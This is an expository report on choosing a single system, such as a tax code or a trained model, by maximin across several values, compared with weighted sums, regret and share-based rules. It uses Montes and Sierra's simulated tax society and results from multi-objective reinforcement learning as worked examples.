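# Maximin across several values: choosing a system by its worst-served value

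## One system, several values: the problem and the terms

A designer can put only one system into use, whether that is a tax code, a set of rules for an online market or a trained model, but several values, such as equality, privacy or safety, bear on whether it is a good one. Maximin is a rule for choosing one option when several standards apply. It selects the option whose lowest score is highest. When the options are designs for a system and the standards are values, maximin selects the design under which the worst-served value does best. Its main rival is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

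A designer needs a rule for choosing among candidates only when none of them is best on every value. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, observe that in general no single solution is best on all objectives. Their example, from structural design, is a bridge, which has to be light, rigid and stable against failure. Values conflict in much the same way. For instance, a tax scheme that equalizes everyone's wealth may let tax cheats prosper along with everyone else.

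### A simulated tax society

Montes and Sierra (2022) built that conflict into a simulated society in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*. The society has 200 agents, simple programs that each start with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. Ten of the agents are evaders, who always try to avoid paying tax, and the other 190 always pay. At every step, the simulation ranks all agents by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Each agent owes a fraction of its wealth in tax, and the fraction depends on its group. The authorities catch each evader with a fixed probability, and an evader who gets caught pays the tax plus a fine, up to the whole of its wealth. The money goes into a common fund, grows by 5% and flows back to all the agents, including the evaders. Each wealth group receives a fixed share of the fund, which its members split equally.

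Four rules govern the model: the five tax rates, the five shares of the fund, the probability of detection (which cannot exceed one half) and the size of the fine. Montes and Sierra call these rules norms, and a complete setting of their twelve numbers a normative system. Each setting is a candidate system, meaning one that the designer could choose. The agents do not reason, so raising fines does not make them more honest. Montes and Sierra warn that the model does not reliably reflect real tax policy. This report uses it only because it provides a complete set of published scores for two competing values.

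To score a candidate, they let the society run for ten steps and look at where it ends. Equality depends on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one agent has nearly everything:

equality = 1 − 2 × (Gini index)

Fairness has a narrow meaning in this society, namely that evaders should end up poor:

fairness = 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest fifth) − 1

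Both scores run from −1 to +1. Because chance decides which evaders get caught, Montes and Sierra average each score over 500 runs. With no taxes, fines or redistribution, the society stays as it began and scores 0.34 on equality and −0.59 on fairness. The fairness figure means that about a fifth of the evaders are in the poorest fifth, as one would expect if evasion were unrelated to wealth.

Montes and Sierra then searched four times for the best setting of the twelve numbers. The first search maximised the alignment score for equality alone, and the second did the same for fairness. The third maximised the product of the two scores, with a minus sign added when both were negative so that two negative scores would not give a positive result. The fourth maximised the lower of the two scores. The scores in the table are theirs, and the mean and minimum are calculated from them.

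| System, by the target of the search | Equality | Fairness | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality alone | 0.95 | −0.28 | 0.335 | −0.28 |
| Fairness alone | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.765 | 0.60 |
| Product of both | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.795 | 0.71 |
| Minimum of both | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Under the equality system, the Gini index falls to about 0.03, so nearly everyone has the same wealth. But only 36% of tax evaders finish in the poorest fifth, and in the sample run that Montes and Sierra plot, most of them end up the richest in the society. The fairness system puts more than 96% of evaders in the poorest fifth, but it also reduces the wealth of many agents who paid their taxes and leaves a Gini index of 0.20. The product system puts 94% of evaders in the poorest fifth, with a Gini index of about 0.15. The system that maximises the minimum puts 87% there, with a Gini index of 0.13.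 In its plotted run, wealth splits into two narrow clusters, one on each side of 50 units, with every evader in the lower one.

The four systems rank in opposite orders on equality and fairness, so any switch the designer makes between them improves one value and harms the other.

### The terms

An *alignment score* measures how well a candidate system serves one value. In the tax society, scores run from −1 (the system strongly opposes the value) through 0 (it is neutral) to +1 (it fully promotes the value). The equality system scores 0.95 on equality and −0.28 on fairness, so a system can serve one value almost perfectly while working against another. The range is the same for every value. Montes and Sierra (2021) hold in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, an earlier paper on the same society, that alignments with different values are comparable only on a fixed scale.

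An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns all of a system's alignment scores into one number, which the designer then maximises. Writers on optimisation call it a scalarization function, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of lecture notes on decisions made over many steps, uses that term. One aggregation rule multiplies the equality and fairness scores. A cruder one uses only the equality score and ignores fairness.

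The *weighted sum* is the linear aggregation rule. Write a₁(x), …, aₘ(x) for the alignments of system x with m values, and choose weights w₁, …, wₘ that are never negative and add up to one. The rule maximises

w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + wₘaₘ(x)

With two values and equal weights, this is the ordinary mean, and the product system ranks first in the table with 0.795. If the designer puts a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on fairness, the equality system ranks first with 0.827, although most of its evaders are outside the poorest fifth. The weights therefore set how much of one value makes up for a loss of another. Equal weights are a common default. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023), for example, scores preferences between states of the world on the same range from −1 to +1 and takes their plain average across several values.

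*Maximin* is the rule that picks the system whose lowest alignment score is highest. In the same notation it maximises

min { a₁(x), a₂(x), …, aₘ(x) }

The lowest scores in the table are −0.28, 0.60, 0.71 and 0.74, so maximin picks the last system. Montes and Sierra call it the compatibility maximising normative system, because they measure how compatible the values are under a system by the lowest alignment. Grand-Clément gives fairness as a motive for the same rule, meaning the wish to perform well in every scenario and not only in the most important ones.

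The two rules give different results for the tax society. Moving from the maximin system to the product system lowers equality by 0.03 and raises fairness by 0.14. Under equal weights, the gain outweighs the loss, and the mean rises from 0.74 to 0.795. Under maximin, the gain doesn't count, because equality is the worst-served value after the move and its score has fallen. Whether a designer should accept that trade is a question about values.

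Some comparisons need no aggregation rule. One system *Pareto dominates* another when it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. In the tax society, a candidate that scored 0.70 on equality and 0.85 on fairness would be pointless to adopt, because the product system beats it on both. A system is *Pareto optimal* when no other system dominates it or, as De Weer and colleagues put it, when it cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. Each of the four systems in the table is Pareto optimal among those four, but the searches may have missed a setting of the twelve numbers that dominates one of them.

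A system is *weakly Pareto optimal* when no other system is better on every value at once. This weaker condition will matter later, but a system can meet it and still be a poor choice, as an example from Grand-Clément shows. He evaluates each policy, a plan for what to do at every step, under two different models of the same decision problem. One policy returns 1 under the first model and 0 under the second. It is weakly Pareto optimal because no policy returns more than 1 under the first model. But another policy returns 1 under the first model and 2 under the second, so a designer who chose the policy with returns of 1 and 0 would lose two units under the second model and gain nothing under the first.

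A *lottery* is a random choice among systems with fixed probabilities, and its score on each value is its expected alignment with that value. Suppose the designer tosses a fair coin to choose between the equality system and the fairness system. The expected scores are 0.775 for equality and 0.325 for fairness, halfway between those of the two systems. Grand-Clément proves a corresponding result for policies. If policies may depend on the whole history of past states and actions, then for any two policies and any probability of choosing between them, there is a single policy whose return under every model is the matching weighted average.

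A lottery between systems can average a combination of scores that no single system on the list has. A lottery with a 12% chance of the equality system and an 88% chance of the product system averages about 0.74 on each value, level with the maximin system. But the society has to live under whichever system is drawn. There is a 12% chance that it gets the equality system, which scores −0.28 on fairness, and the drawn system's lower score averages only 0.59.

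An average can also differ from a single outcome within one system, because each alignment is an average over many runs. Montes and Sierra average over the runs first and then take the minimum. They point out that taking the lower score in each run and then averaging would be a different target and could lead to a different system. Their maximin system therefore protects the worst-served value on average, but not necessarily in any particular run.

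### Where the rule comes from

Maximin comes from statistics. The University of St Andrews' biography *Abraham Wald* traces it to a 1939 paper in which Wald treated hypothesis testing and estimation as special cases of one decision problem. He worked with losses, so his version minimises the largest expected loss and is called minimax. The same rule stated in terms of gains is maximin. Another account from the University of St Andrews records a dispute over how much he owed to a 1928 paper by John von Neumann. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, treats solutions that minimise average risk alongside those that minimise maximum risk. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, describes the rule's later role in many other disciplines.

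John Rawls brought maximin into political philosophy in 1971 as a principle for the basic structure of a society. According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), he applied it only to primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, and disagreed with John Harsanyi, who had argued for adding up utilities. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences or judgments into one decision. Its formal counterpart to Rawls's principle is the egalitarian rule, which selects the alternative that gives the worst-off individual the most. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) states the same idea as a condition on procedures that merge people's judgments on a set of issues, and calls it the maximin property.

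The arithmetic is the same in all these settings, but the minimum is taken over different things. Wald takes it over possible states of the world, Rawls over people's positions in society, and Montes and Sierra over values. The difference matters when a designer borrows a justification along with the formula. A person who ends up worst off has grounds for complaint, but when a value is badly served, the only people with grounds for complaint are those who care about it or whom it protects.

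### The order of the task

A designer choosing one system for several values first decides which values count and how to measure each on a common scale. Every later step depends on these decisions, as the narrow meaning of fairness in the tax society shows. The designer then scores the candidates and removes any that another candidate dominates. If more than one remains, the designer needs an aggregation rule and a reason for it. Applying the rule is easy for a table of four systems and much harder when the candidates are all the possible settings of twelve numbers. Finally, the designer compares what the worst-served value has gained with what the other values have lost. Choosing the maximin system over the product system gains 0.03 of equality and loses 0.14 of fairness.

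## Choosing the values and scoring them on one scale

The system chosen under maximin depends on which values the designer listed and how the designer turned each one into a number. In the tax society, moving one formula by a few hundredths is enough to change the winner.

### From a value to a number

The word "equality" names nothing that a designer can measure directly. In a tax system it may mean that wealth ends up evenly spread, and in a household that the chores do. Montes and Sierra, who use this pair of examples, therefore score the concrete goal that stands for a value in a given setting, and they leave the choice of goal to the designer. Formally, each value gets a function f that grades every possible state of the society, and the alignment of system x is the expected grade of the final state:

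a(x) = E[ f(final state under x) ]

The score depends only on the last state, so a scheme that ruins people for nine steps and restores them at the tenth scores as high as one that never hurt them. Montes and Sierra note that a designer could instead grade every state along the way, but would then have to decide how to combine the grades, for example by taking their average or their minimum.

An earlier paper, *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), scores from −1 to +1 how much a person prefers one state to another with regard to one value. A norm's alignment with that value is the average preference for the next state over the current one, across every step of every path that the society could follow under the norm. In practice, the paper estimates this average from randomly sampled paths.

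This average measures change, whereas Montes and Sierra's function measures the society's final state. *Measuring Value Alignment*, which restates the average for Markov decision processes (models in which the next state depends only on the current state and action), gives the example of a self-driving car. A car that always drives slowly stays safe, so nothing changes and its alignment with safety is 0. A car that drives fast when conditions are safe scores about −0.22. A value that the system serves perfectly from start to finish therefore scores 0. A designer who applied maximin to these scores would treat safety as worse served than a value that had risen from terrible to poor.

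How a value is interpreted can also reverse a ranking. Sierra and colleagues show this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 6 and mutual defection gives each 3, while a lone defector gets 9 and the other player nothing. They compare three norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a rising tax that takes nothing from a gain of 3, 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. They then give one player four possible interpretations of "equality". At one extreme, the player prefers a smaller relative gap between the two players' winnings, and at the other, the player simply prefers more personal gain, which is hardly equality. When that player always cooperates and the opponent acts at random, the rising tax ranks first under the relative-gap interpretation and last under the personal-gain one. All three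 norms tie under the two interpretations in between.

Because these preferences belong to individuals, a designer who wants one score per value also has to combine different people's scores. Sierra and colleagues point out that the order of combining across people and values can matter, although it makes no difference when every step is an average. It does matter with maximin. Suppose one person scores a system 1 on equality and 0 on fairness, and another scores it 0 on equality and 1 on fairness. Averaging across people first gives 0.5 on both values, so the minimum is 0.5. Taking each person's minimum first gives 0 for both people, so the average is 0.

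### Learning the scores from comparisons

A hand-written formula may miss what people mean by a value. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to learn the alignment function instead. The method takes pairs of options, records which option in each pair is better aligned with a value, and trains a neural network whose scores reproduce the answers. The link between scores and answers is the Bradley–Terry model:

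strength of preference for x over y = exp(a(x)) / (exp(a(x)) + exp(a(y)))

A strength of 0.5 means x and y are equally aligned, and a strength near 1 means x is much more aligned than y. The formula depends only on the difference a(x) − a(y), so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any of the strengths.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that training to a perfect fit recovers the true scores on the compared examples only up to an unknown constant, with a separate constant for each value. This holds even when the strengths of preference are exact and the comparisons link all the examples. They prove that the constants are harmless if the designer combines the values linearly. The proof does not extend to taking the minimum, and one of their examples shows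 why it could not.

The example has two car routes. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who counts efficiency twice gets totals of −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway, and takes the highway. Maximin selects the city route because its lowest score is −2.0, while the highway's is −2.1. Adding 0.5 to both efficiency scores doesn't change how the routes compare on efficiency. Both weighted totals rise by 1, so the driver still takes the highway. But the lowest scores are now −2.0 for the city route and −1.6 for the highway, so maximin selects the highway too.

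The exception is when alignment is a linear function of p measured features. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen examples can then recover the scores exactly. But the zero point comes from the linear form, which gives a score of zero to any option with zero on every feature, and not from anything people said about how well the value is served.

Ratings contain more information than comparisons. When exact strengths of preference are unavailable, the same paper suggests asking people to rate each option on a numerical scale and computing the strengths from pairs of ratings. That calculation again uses only the differences between ratings. A designer who intends to use maximin would do better to keep the ratings themselves, provided raters mean the same thing by a 4 on efficiency as by a 4 on sustainability.

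At least one study has applied learned scores to real choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) used data on 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom chose between two routes nine times. The three values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The travellers made the choices, but the researchers built the comparisons for each value from the route data. A faster route counted as more time-efficient and a cheaper one as more cost-efficient. A route counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. When one route had fewer changes but the other had the shorter interval, which happened in 28% of cases, the model could rank either as more comfortable.

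The learned functions reproduced every one of the constructed comparisons. But when the researchers fitted one set of weights to all the travellers, comfort received 0.99 of the weight and time and cost almost none. They suspect that the model's freedom in the 28% led to this result. If so, the loosely defined comfort value captured preferences that had little to do with comfort. The perfect fit also doesn't show that the scores have the right levels, because the measure of fit depends only on whether the scores put each pair in the right order. Stretching the scale without changing the order would give the same fit.

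Some values are also harder to learn than others. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) used simulated agents to test a version for sequences of actions. On comparisons held back from the initial training data, the learned scores agreed with the agents about 95% of the time or more for two values in a firefighting task. In a driving task, agreement was about 88% for safety and 75% for comfort. An error in one value's score can decide a maximin choice if that score is the lowest.

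### What each rule assumes about the scales

Scores on different values can be comparable in *level*, meaning that it makes sense to say one value is worse served than another under the same system, or in *units*, meaning that it makes sense to say a gain on one value is larger than a loss on another. Maximin needs comparable levels, and the weighted sum needs comparable units. Suppose two rooms have thermometers with degrees of the same size but unknown zeros. We can tell which room warmed up more but not which room is colder, so the readings are comparable only in units.

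Maximin makes the same choice after any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, as long as the designer applies the same one to every value, because the lowest score stays the lowest. For instance, raising every tax score to the fifth power leaves −1, 0 and +1 unchanged and preserves the order of all the scores, so the maximin system still has the highest minimum. The ranking by mean does change, and the product system, which had the highest mean of the four, drops to third.

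The weighted sum makes the same choice if the designer adds a different constant to each value and multiplies all the values by one common positive factor:

new score on value i = b × (old score on value i) + kᵢ, with b > 0

Every system's total then changes in the same way, so the ranking by total stays the same, but maximin's choice can change. If the designer subtracts 0.05 from every fairness score, the maximin system's lowest score falls to 0.69 while the product system's stays at 0.71, so maximin selects the product system instead. Subtracting any amount between 0.03 and 0.17 would have the same result. Subtracting 0.05 moves the fairness formula's neutral point from 50% of evaders being in the poorest fifth to 52.5%. It would be hard to argue that either figure is the true neutral point.

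Changing the units of one value can change which system has the highest sum. If the designer triples the fairness scores, the equal-weights choice moves from the product system to the fairness system. Tripling a score has the same effect as tripling its weight, so the designer can correct for the units when setting the weights. Plain maximin has no weights, so the designer must get both the zero and the unit right in the formulas themselves.

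Scoring two values on the same range does not make their scores comparable. Montes and Sierra chose the bounds of −1 and +1 for convenience. Saying that their maximin system serves equality and fairness equally well means judging that a Gini index of 0.13 is as good for equality as having 87% of evaders in the poorest fifth is for fairness. The neutral points are open to the same doubt. A Gini index of 0.5 scores 0 on equality, and the society already scores well above 0 before any policy applies. Fairness scores 0 when half the evaders are in the poorest fifth, although chance would put only a fifth of them there.

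Some people would reject all such judgements because they hold that values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention this as one reason why human preferences may be incomplete. Sierra and colleagues accept that their consequentialist view, which judges norms by their outcomes, commits them to commensurable values, though not to any one way of combining them. If values are incommensurable, there is no lowest score for maximin to raise and no rate at which the sum can trade one value against another.

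### Measuring against a baseline and a best case

A designer who distrusts the raw levels can measure each score against what is achievable. The natural baseline in the tax society is the absence of any policy, with 0.34 on equality and −0.59 on fairness. The best scores that the searches found are 0.95 and 0.93. Each system's share of the attainable gain on a value is then

share = (score − baseline) / (best − baseline)

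The denominator is 0.61 for equality and 1.52 for fairness, so a gain of 0.01 in equality counts as much as a gain of about 0.025 in fairness.

Maximising the lowest share is closely related to a solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 for bargaining between two parties. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained from an agreement, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Here the values take the place of the parties.

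A third option is *minimax regret*. A system's regret on a value is the best available score for that value minus the system's own score. The rule selects the system whose largest regret is smallest. The table compares the three methods using the published scores.

| System, by the target of the search | Lowest raw score | Equality share | Fairness share | Lowest share | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
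| Equality alone | −0.28 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.21 |
| Fairness alone | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Product of both | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Minimum of both | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.21 |

The maximin system ranks first among the four by all three methods. Its raw scores for fairness and equality are both 0.74, but it achieves 88% of the attainable gain in fairness and only 66% of the gain in equality, so equality becomes the worst-served value. A search that maximised the lowest share would therefore look for a system that gives up some fairness for more equality. A system with raw scores of 0.80 on equality and 0.60 on fairness would have shares of 75% and 78%, so it would easily beat the maximin system, although its lowest raw score is far below 0.74.

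Montes and Sierra did not search for such a system, so it is unclear whether any setting of the twelve numbers reaches those scores. Improvement is possible at least on average, because a lottery with a 22% chance of the equality system and a 78% chance of the maximin system gives an expected share of about 0.73 on each value.

All three methods apply maximin, but to different numbers. Minimising the largest regret is the same as maximising the lowest score after shifting each value's scores so that the best is zero. Regret therefore doesn't depend on where the designer put the zero of each formula, though it still depends on the units, while shares depend on neither. Shares require the further assumption that attaining all the possible gain on one value matters as much as attaining all of it on another. If the possible gain in equality were tiny, a large share of it might not be worth much.

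The two relative methods also depend on which candidates are on the list. Suppose the designer removes the equality system, which none of the three methods would have chosen. The best equality score is now 0.74. The largest regret becomes 0.19 for the maximin system and 0.05 for the product system, and the lowest shares become 0.88 and 0.93, so both relative methods switch to the product system. Maximin on raw scores still selects the same system as before. The relative methods therefore give interested parties a reason to fight over which proposals that cannot win stay on the list.

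The choice of baseline also matters. Montes and Sierra use theirs to divide credit for the improvement among the four norms, and they offer no general method for finding a baseline in other models. For a real government, the existing tax code might be a better reference point than no taxes. If the baseline in the tax society were 0 on both values, the maximin system's shares would be 0.78 for equality and 0.80 for fairness, and the shortfall in equality would almost disappear.

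### Which values are on the list

Listing the same value more than once can change a system's mean score but not its lowest score. Suppose the designer lists fairness, deterrence and respect for the law as separate values but measures all three by the share of evaders in the poorest fifth. With equal weights on the four entries, the fairness system now has the highest mean, 0.85 against 0.84 for the product system. Each system's lowest score is unchanged. This protects against double counting when several people draw up the list and their concerns overlap. The protection is weaker when the measures of a shared concern differ slightly, because each one is another chance for a low score.

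Adding a new value can only lower the best attainable minimum or leave it unchanged, because a system's minimum over the longer list is at most its minimum over the shorter one. In the published tax settings, the four systems, in the order of the table, fine evaders 61%, 56%, 77% and 85% of their wealth. Suppose the designer adds leniency as a third value and scores it as 1 − 2 × (fine). The leniency scores are −0.22, −0.12, −0.54 and −0.70. The best minimum among the four falls from 0.74 to −0.12, and the choice moves to the fairness system, which has the smallest fine. A fresh search over all the settings might find a minimum above −0.12, but adding leniency late would still have changed the choice.

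A value that no system can serve well has even more influence. The tax society has 10 evaders and 40 places in the poorest fifth, so a perfect fairness score is possible. Montes and Sierra warn that with more than 40 evaders the designer would have to change the formula, because no system could reach the top of the scale. With 80 evaders, at most half could be in the poorest fifth, and fairness could never exceed 0. As long as equality stayed above 0, fairness would always be the lowest score, and maximin would maximise fairness alone.

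Suppose instead that no candidate can improve the hopeless value at all, so every candidate scores −0.8 on it and higher on everything else. All the candidates then tie under maximin, and only a tie-breaking rule such as leximin can separate them. Under a weighted sum, a value on which all candidates score the same doesn't affect the ranking. Measuring shares of the attainable gain helps when some progress is possible, because the best candidate on that value then scores 1. When no candidate improves on the baseline, calculating the share would mean dividing by zero, so the designer has to leave the value out of the comparison.

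Neither rule protects a value that is missing from the list. In the tax society, the maximin system has the highest fine of the four systems and shares the highest detection rate, 45%, even though it does not achieve the most fairness. Montes and Sierra call this surprising. The search's target included no penalty for harsh fines, so the search could select one. A designer who cares about leniency has to list it in advance, because raising the lowest listed score does nothing for an unlisted value.

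In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model the general problem of an objective that includes only some of the things people care about, when those things compete for limited resources. They identify conditions under which optimising any such objective without limit makes people arbitrarily badly off overall. They propose two remedies, neither of which maximin can replace: basing the objective on the full state of the world, or letting people revise it as the optimisation proceeds.

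### Scores that people report

People who report their own scores have an interest in which system is chosen, a problem that doesn't arise when the score is computed from the Gini index. Suppose one group in the tax society reports how well each system serves equality, and another reports on fairness. If both are honest, maximin selects the system with 0.74 on each value. If the fairness group reports 0.70 for that system, the product system wins with its minimum of 0.71, and true fairness rises from 0.74 to 0.88. The equality group can respond by reporting 0.69 for the product system instead of 0.71. Each group gains by reporting too low a score for the system that the other group prefers.

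The fairness group can change the choice without singling out a system. If it lowers all its reports by 0.05, maximin selects the product system, for the same reason that a shift in the formula had that effect. Lowering every report equally does not change which system a weighted sum selects, because every total falls by the same amount. To change that choice, a group must misstate the differences between systems. With equal weights, the equality group would have to understate the product system's equality by more than 0.11 to get the maximin system chosen instead.

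That makes the sum harder to manipulate with small lies, but not with large ones. The equality system wins under both rules if the equality group reports −1 for every other system. A bounded scale limits how far a group can exaggerate, but the bounds here are too wide to prevent this.

Using regret or shares cancels out a blanket complaint, but a group can now sway the choice by exaggerating how good things could be, as well as how bad they are. Under minimax regret, for example, the fairness group can report 1.00 for the fairness system, whose true score is 0.93. The maximin system's largest regret then rises from 0.21 to 0.26, above the product system's 0.24, so the choice moves to the product system.

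Scoring by measured outcomes, as Montes and Sierra do, keeps the groups from misreporting, but their interests still conflict, and they can argue about the formula instead. For example, moving the neutral point of fairness by 2.5 percentage points helps the fairness group as much as lowering all its reports by 0.05 would.

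## How the minimum and the weighted sum select different systems

With two values, a designer can plot each candidate system as a point, with its first score on the horizontal axis and its second on the vertical axis. In the tax society, the equality system is at (0.95, −0.28) and the fairness system is at (0.60, 0.93). Each aggregation rule has contour lines, which join points that the rule ranks equally. The two rules can select different systems because the contours of the weighted sum are straight, while those of the minimum have a right-angled corner.

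### Straight lines and corners

All points with the same weighted sum c lie on the line

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ = c

which has a slope of −w₁/w₂. A larger c gives a parallel line further up and to the right. To find the highest weighted sum, the designer slides the line in that direction until it touches only the last candidate. When the candidates form a continuous curve, the line ends up tangent to it, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) illustrates.

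A straight line means that the weighted sum trades one value for another at a fixed rate. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains each weight as the amount that one unit of an objective adds to the total. With a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on fairness, a gain of 0.01 in equality makes up for a loss of 0.09 in fairness. The rate is the same whether fairness stands at 0.9 or at −0.9, so even when fairness is already badly served, offsetting a further loss takes no larger a gain in equality.

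The points whose minimum is c form an L with its corner at (c, c), one arm running straight up and the other to the right. Moving outwards along an arm raises one score but leaves the minimum unchanged. As c increases, the corner moves up the diagonal, where both scores are equal, and maximin selects the last candidate the L touches.

On each side of the diagonal, the minimum equals a weighted sum that gives all the weight to the lower score. The product system scores 0.71 on equality and 0.88 on fairness, so only its equality counts. Raising its equality by 0.01 would raise the minimum by 0.01, but raising its fairness to 1 would not change the minimum.

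### Why the maximin scores often come out equal

Montes and Sierra's fourth search ended with 0.74 on both values, though they remark that nothing in its target required equal scores. Small exchanges between the values explain the result. Suppose a system scores lower on equality than on fairness, and the designer can give up a little fairness for a little more equality. The exchange raises the lower score, so the original system was not the maximin choice. The same reasoning applies when fairness is lower. If small exchanges are always possible in both directions, the maximin choice must have equal scores.

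Lotteries make such exchanges possible. Suppose a system has a single worst-served value and another candidate does better on that value. A lottery that selects the other candidate with a small enough probability, and the original system otherwise, slightly raises the lowest expected score and keeps the other expected scores above it. So when lotteries count as candidates, a maximin choice can have a single worst-served value only if no candidate does better on that value.

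In the example from Grand-Clément, each policy has a return under each of two models, and no policy can return more than 1 under the first. The maximin policies are those that return 1 under the first model and anything from 1 to 2 under the second. They all tie because their lower return is 1, and no trade-off between the two models can raise it.

Adding leniency to the tax table has a similar effect. Maximin chooses the fairness system, which scores far lower on leniency than on the other two values. But none of the other three systems has a smaller fine, so even a lottery among the four could not raise the leniency score.

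Scores can also differ because the list of candidates is incomplete. If Montes and Sierra had stopped after three searches, the list would have lacked a better compromise that existed in the simulation, and maximin would have selected the product system, with 0.71 on equality and 0.88 on fairness.

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply maximin to programs that learn a policy from rewards by trial and error. They illustrate the maximin solution as the point where the edge of the attainable set crosses the diagonal, on which all scores are equal, and attribute this to an "equalizer rule". But the scores are far from equal in one of their experiments, where a program has limited time to collect objects in a maze that contains one object of the first type and three of the second. Their method collects an average of 0.96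 objects of the first type and 2.88 of the second. The best possible result is (1, 3), the maximum for both objectives. Since the objectives do not conflict in this maze, that result is optimal under both maximin and every weighted sum with positive weights.

Maximin does not favour equal scores for their own sake. It would choose the product system, whose lower score is 0.71, over a system with 0.70 on both values. But unequal scores at the end of a search are still worth checking. If only one value has the lowest score and another candidate does better on it, some lottery between the two systems has a higher minimum, and a single system may have one too.

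### Systems that no weights select

Consider three candidates: A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1) and C scores (0.4, 0.4). Maximin selects C, because the lowest score is 0 under both A and B. Now give the first value a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w. The weighted sums are

A: w  B: 1 − w  C: 0.4

Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so A or B beats C for every choice of weights, even though C is Pareto optimal. On the plot, C lies below the straight line from A to B, so any line of equal weighted sum through C has A or B on its higher-scoring side.

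*ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a tool for interactive optimisation, uses the standard terms for this distinction. An undominated point is *supported* if it maximises some weighted sum and *unsupported* if it does not. C is unsupported, but if it scored (0.6, 0.6), it would lie above the line from A to B, and the weighted sum would select it for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

A continuous range of candidates can have the same problem. Suppose a designer can choose any setting t from 0 to 1, and the resulting scores are t² and (1 − t)². The curve of possible scores bends towards the origin. The weighted sum, wt² + (1 − w)(1 − t)², is a U-shaped function of t, so it is always highest at one of the two ends, where the scores are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Maximin selects t = 0.5, which scores 0.25 on each value. If the scores were instead t and √(1 − t²), they would trace a quarter of a circle that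 bulges outwards, and each point on it could be selected by some choice of weights. Equal weights would then select the same point as maximin, with a score of about 0.71 on each value.

When the curve sags, gradually changing w makes the winning setting jump from one end of the dial to the other as w passes 0.5. A designer who tries several weights and sees only extreme systems might conclude that no compromise exists. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* warns of this tendency towards extremes and calls the weighted sum problematic when the shape of the curve is unknown.

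A lottery that chooses between A and B by a fair coin toss has expected scores of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both values. A designer who can use lotteries and judges them by their expected scores therefore has no reason to choose C. But the lottery always selects a system that scores 0 on one value, whereas C guarantees 0.4 on both.

In reinforcement learning, whether every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum can depend on whether policies may choose actions at random. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that when policies can randomise, the attainable scores form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. Every Pareto optimal policy then maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. When policies must be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same situation, some Pareto optimal policies may not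 maximise any weighted sum.

Randomising can also raise the minimum. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how mixtures of deterministic policies can reach fairer combinations of scores than any single one of them. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that with K objectives, the best policy is a mixture of at most K deterministic ones. The proof assumes a rule that rewards any improvement on any objective, which the minimum does not. The same bound still applies to the minimum because a maximin point always lies on the boundary of the polytope, so with two values, mixing two policies is enough.

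These results assume that every mixture is available. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) calls this an idealisation for any single parameterisation, such as one neural network. If two trained networks each serve one value well, there may be no parameter setting of a single network that reproduces a random choice between them. The designer could keep both networks and pick one at random for each use, but would then be deploying two systems.

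Weights can still be useful if the designer multiplies each value's shortfall from the best attainable score by a weight, then chooses the system whose largest product is smallest. Writers on optimisation call this weighted form of minimax regret the Tchebycheff method. In the example, the shortfalls are (0, 1) for A, (1, 0) for B and (0.6, 0.6) for C. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the largest products are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C, so the method selects C. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, they are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.54, so it selects A. Reversing those weights selects B.

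Qiu and colleagues show that this method can reach any Pareto optimal policy with a suitable choice of positive weights, whether or not policies may randomise. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) notes that aggregation rules in general lack this guarantee.

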